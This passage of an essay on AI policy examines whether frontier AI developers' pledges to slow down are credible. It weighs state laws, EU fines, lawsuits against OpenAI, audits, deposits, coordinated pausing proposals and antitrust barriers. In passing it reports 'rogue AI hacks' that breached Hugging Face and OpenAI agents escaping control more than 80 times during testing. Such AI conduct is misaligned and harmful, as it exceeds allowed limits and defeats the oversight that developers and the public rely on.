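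Patell and Guest add that a sum that is very large today might seem trivial after AI has brought enormous economic growth. A developer's deposit has the same weakness, since a company might badly miss $1 billion while raising money to train its next model but hardly notice the loss once it is far ahead of its rivals.

They also warn that intentions can change, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. A penalty that falls on the company regardless of who runs it gives some protection against this, and is more reliable than a chief executive's personal honesty.

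### Laws on published safety frameworks

California has gone some way towards penalising companies that break their pledges. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

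In California, a company that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Breaking a pledge therefore carries a possible financial penalty once a company has written the pledge into its framework.

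The penalty is too small to deter a false pledge on its own. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so if a rival's slowdown brought it one extra day's revenue, it would gain more than the maximum fine for one violation.

Companies also write the rules they have to follow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". But according to the National Law Review, a company can change its rules if it updates its published framework within 30 days of any material change. SB 53 therefore discourages a company from secretly breaking a promise but allows it to drop one openly. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in this way. The threat of a fine may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since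 vague promises are harder to break.

Opinions differ on how well California can check compliance with SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to do it, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi et al. (2026) are more favorable in *Trust but Verify*. They describe the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and empowering public bodies to verify what the companies say, but they too think California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system.

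The Midas Project's case against OpenAI shows how much enforcement of a pledge depends on outsiders. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in its May framework to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, a preview of that model, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations, which would cost OpenAI at most $3 million if a court counted each release once.

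OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied, and said its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI published no tiers, and outsiders cannot see whether it assigned any internally.

SB 53 also did not cover the year's best-known failure, the breach of Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. One reason may be that the law treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. In August, OpenAI called for an amendment requiring developers to watch for serious incidents while training and testing models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A company that sincerely wanted joint restraint would want such a law because it would bind rivals too, but supporting one in a LinkedIn post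 is also cheap talk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents. The state's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce it. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard. Having three states monitor developers makes violations more likely to be caught, even if each fine is modest.

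The European Union can impose larger fines. Under its AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the Act. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which might well deter it from skipping a safety test. The fine would deter a false pledge to slow down only if the company had a legal duty to keep that pledge, and the code does not ask rivals to slow down together.

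### Misleading the public and investors

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies.

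OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If 80 of those cases each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000.

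The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. This remedy is a more promising deterrent because it grows with the gain. But even if a court always took exactly what a liar had gained, a liar with Aumann's payoffs would end up with 7, the same as if it had never pledged. Because courts do not catch every liar, and may take years to penalize those they do catch, giving up profits deters false pledges only if courts add other penalties.

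A promise to slow down is also harder to attack in court than a claim about present practice. If a company says it monitors every test and it does not, the statement is false when made. If it promises restraint and later races, a prosecutor alleging deception will usually have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise. Rivals would like to know this too, but they have no subpoena power, and even the state, which does, has trouble finding out. The attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He now complains that the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

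Under securities law, a company going public must describe its business and its risks, and investors who lose money can sue over material misstatements. American law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings. A developer preparing to list its shares therefore has reason to be careful about what it promises.

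Investors can claim only for their losses. They might sue a developer that hid a dangerous practice if its shares fell when the practice became public. But if a developer broke a pledge to slow down and won the race as a result, its shares would probably rise, and its investors would have no losses to claim for.

### Staff and customers

Some employees have resigned over safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes him and another OpenAI safety researcher who resigned a few months later. That researcher blamed the race between labs, saying that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would face rivals who cut corners to catch up.

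Resignations like these embarrass a company and deprive it of scarce skills, but two cases do not show that the harm is enough to change its plans. The people who leave are also the most likely to have argued for restraint, so a company that breaks its pledge may meet less internal opposition the next time.

Employees may matter more as witnesses. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who report safety risks, requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, and lets successful whistleblowers recover their lawyers' fees. New York's attorney general has also encouraged complaints from AI workers. These measures make a secret breach more likely to come out, which strengthens every other penalty.

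Customers have less reason to punish a developer for racing. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. A developer's customers would similarly benefit if it broke a promise to its competitors, because they would get a better model sooner. Employees who own shares would benefit too.

People are more likely to object when a product hurts them. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI before California did, but their suits claimed that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults. Such suits give a developer reason to keep promises that protect its users, and have little bearing on a promise to train its next model more slowly.

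### Audits and deposits

Even without a penalty, an auditor can make pledges informative by exposing developers that do not intend to keep them. But all such developers may pledge, and a company may initially see only a 50 per cent chance that its rival is honest. In that case, the company can rely on the pledge of a rival the auditor has not exposed only if the auditor exposes more than six in seven dishonest developers and never accuses an honest one.

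That standard is hard to meet for evaluators who work under redactions or limits on access, as those now at Anthropic and OpenAI do. They can more easily confirm that a safeguard is in place today than find out what a company will do when its next model is ready. But if they stay, they can report a breach soon after it happens, which gives the company less time to benefit from it.

A deposit gives a developer something to lose if it breaks its pledge, so nobody has to guess its intentions. But an auditor still has to decide whether the pledge was broken, and the pledge needs more precise terms than Altman's promise to slow down. An auditor could determine, for example, whether a company had started a training run above an agreed size before an agreed date.

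### Pauses triggered by a failed test

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a pledge with a more definite trigger. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the failure and do the same. Work would resume only when the models met agreed safety thresholds.

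This arrangement makes it less costly for a developer to report a dangerous result, since it no longer has to pause alone. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who checks compliance and how they enforce it:

| Version | Who checks | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The developers themselves | Contractual penalties |
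| Mutual auditor | One auditor with access to every developer's models | The auditor, under its contracts with developers |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Administrative fines |

They would prefer any of the other options to voluntary pausing, which is closest to an unbonded pledge, and consider the mutual auditor particularly promising. Its tests would be the same for every developer and probably less biased than a company's own, since a company can choose tests that its models will pass.

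Developers could set a far larger penalty in a pausing agreement than SB 53 does. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it, but compensation might be enough. In Aumann's game, a developer that restrains while its rival races loses 9 points compared with joint restraint, and the rival gains only 1 by deceiving it. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, the betrayed player loses 80 (10 instead of 90) and the liar gains 50. If a court made the liar pay for the whole loss, lying would not be worthwhile in either game. However, it would be hard to prove how much a slowdown had cost a company.

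Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement, and point out that a signatory could still pay the penalty and carry on. They also worry that a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

### What antitrust law lets rivals agree

A contract in which competitors promise to produce less and compensate each other for breaches also closely resembles a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts automatically condemn some of these agreements, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead thinks that a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as a restriction on output, which is a classic violation of the Act.

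Antitrust law targets agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down faces much less legal risk than one that arranges it with a rival. Felstead illustrates the difference with OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Promising to stop competing might count as a decision by one company alone, but assisting the other project would presumably require its consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement.

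Antitrust law therefore encourages developers to make separate public statements, the least credible kind of promise. These carry the least legal risk but do not commit rivals to anything. Even these statements can lead to lawsuits, as when passengers sued airlines over executives' talk of "capacity discipline".

Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers might avoid the antitrust problem by each signing a separate contract with the same third party, though they say they are not antitrust experts. This may not work, because American courts can treat parallel contracts with one intermediary as a conspiracy if the competitors understood that they were acting together. A pause that each developer accepts only because the others have accepted it would closely fit that description. If the law required the pause, developers would not need to agree to it among themselves.

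Uncertainty alone may be enough to put companies off. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. He discusses several ways to give developers more legal protection:

- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** This law makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research ventures and limits the damages their members may owe, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could admit restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, if they were temporary, transparent and open to review.
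- **An exemption for sharing information.** A 2015 law already lets companies exchange information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust law. Congress could do the same for dangers from frontier AI.
- **New guidelines.** The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They could issue new ones that protect safety research.
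- **A business review.** Developers can ask the Department of Justice for its view of a specific plan before they carry it out.

Only the change to the research act would directly protect an agreement to slow down. The exemption for sharing information would let developers warn each other about a failed test, but each would still have to decide alone whether to pause. If joint pauses were protected, someone would also have to check that the danger was real, since developers, like airlines, could use a common excuse to cut supply and raise prices.

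A business review would burden the companies more than guidelines would, but it needs no new law. Asking for one would also be some evidence that a developer intends to keep its promise. A company that planned to race could gain from a rival's trust, but it would have little reason to pay lawyers to help make its own promise enforceable.
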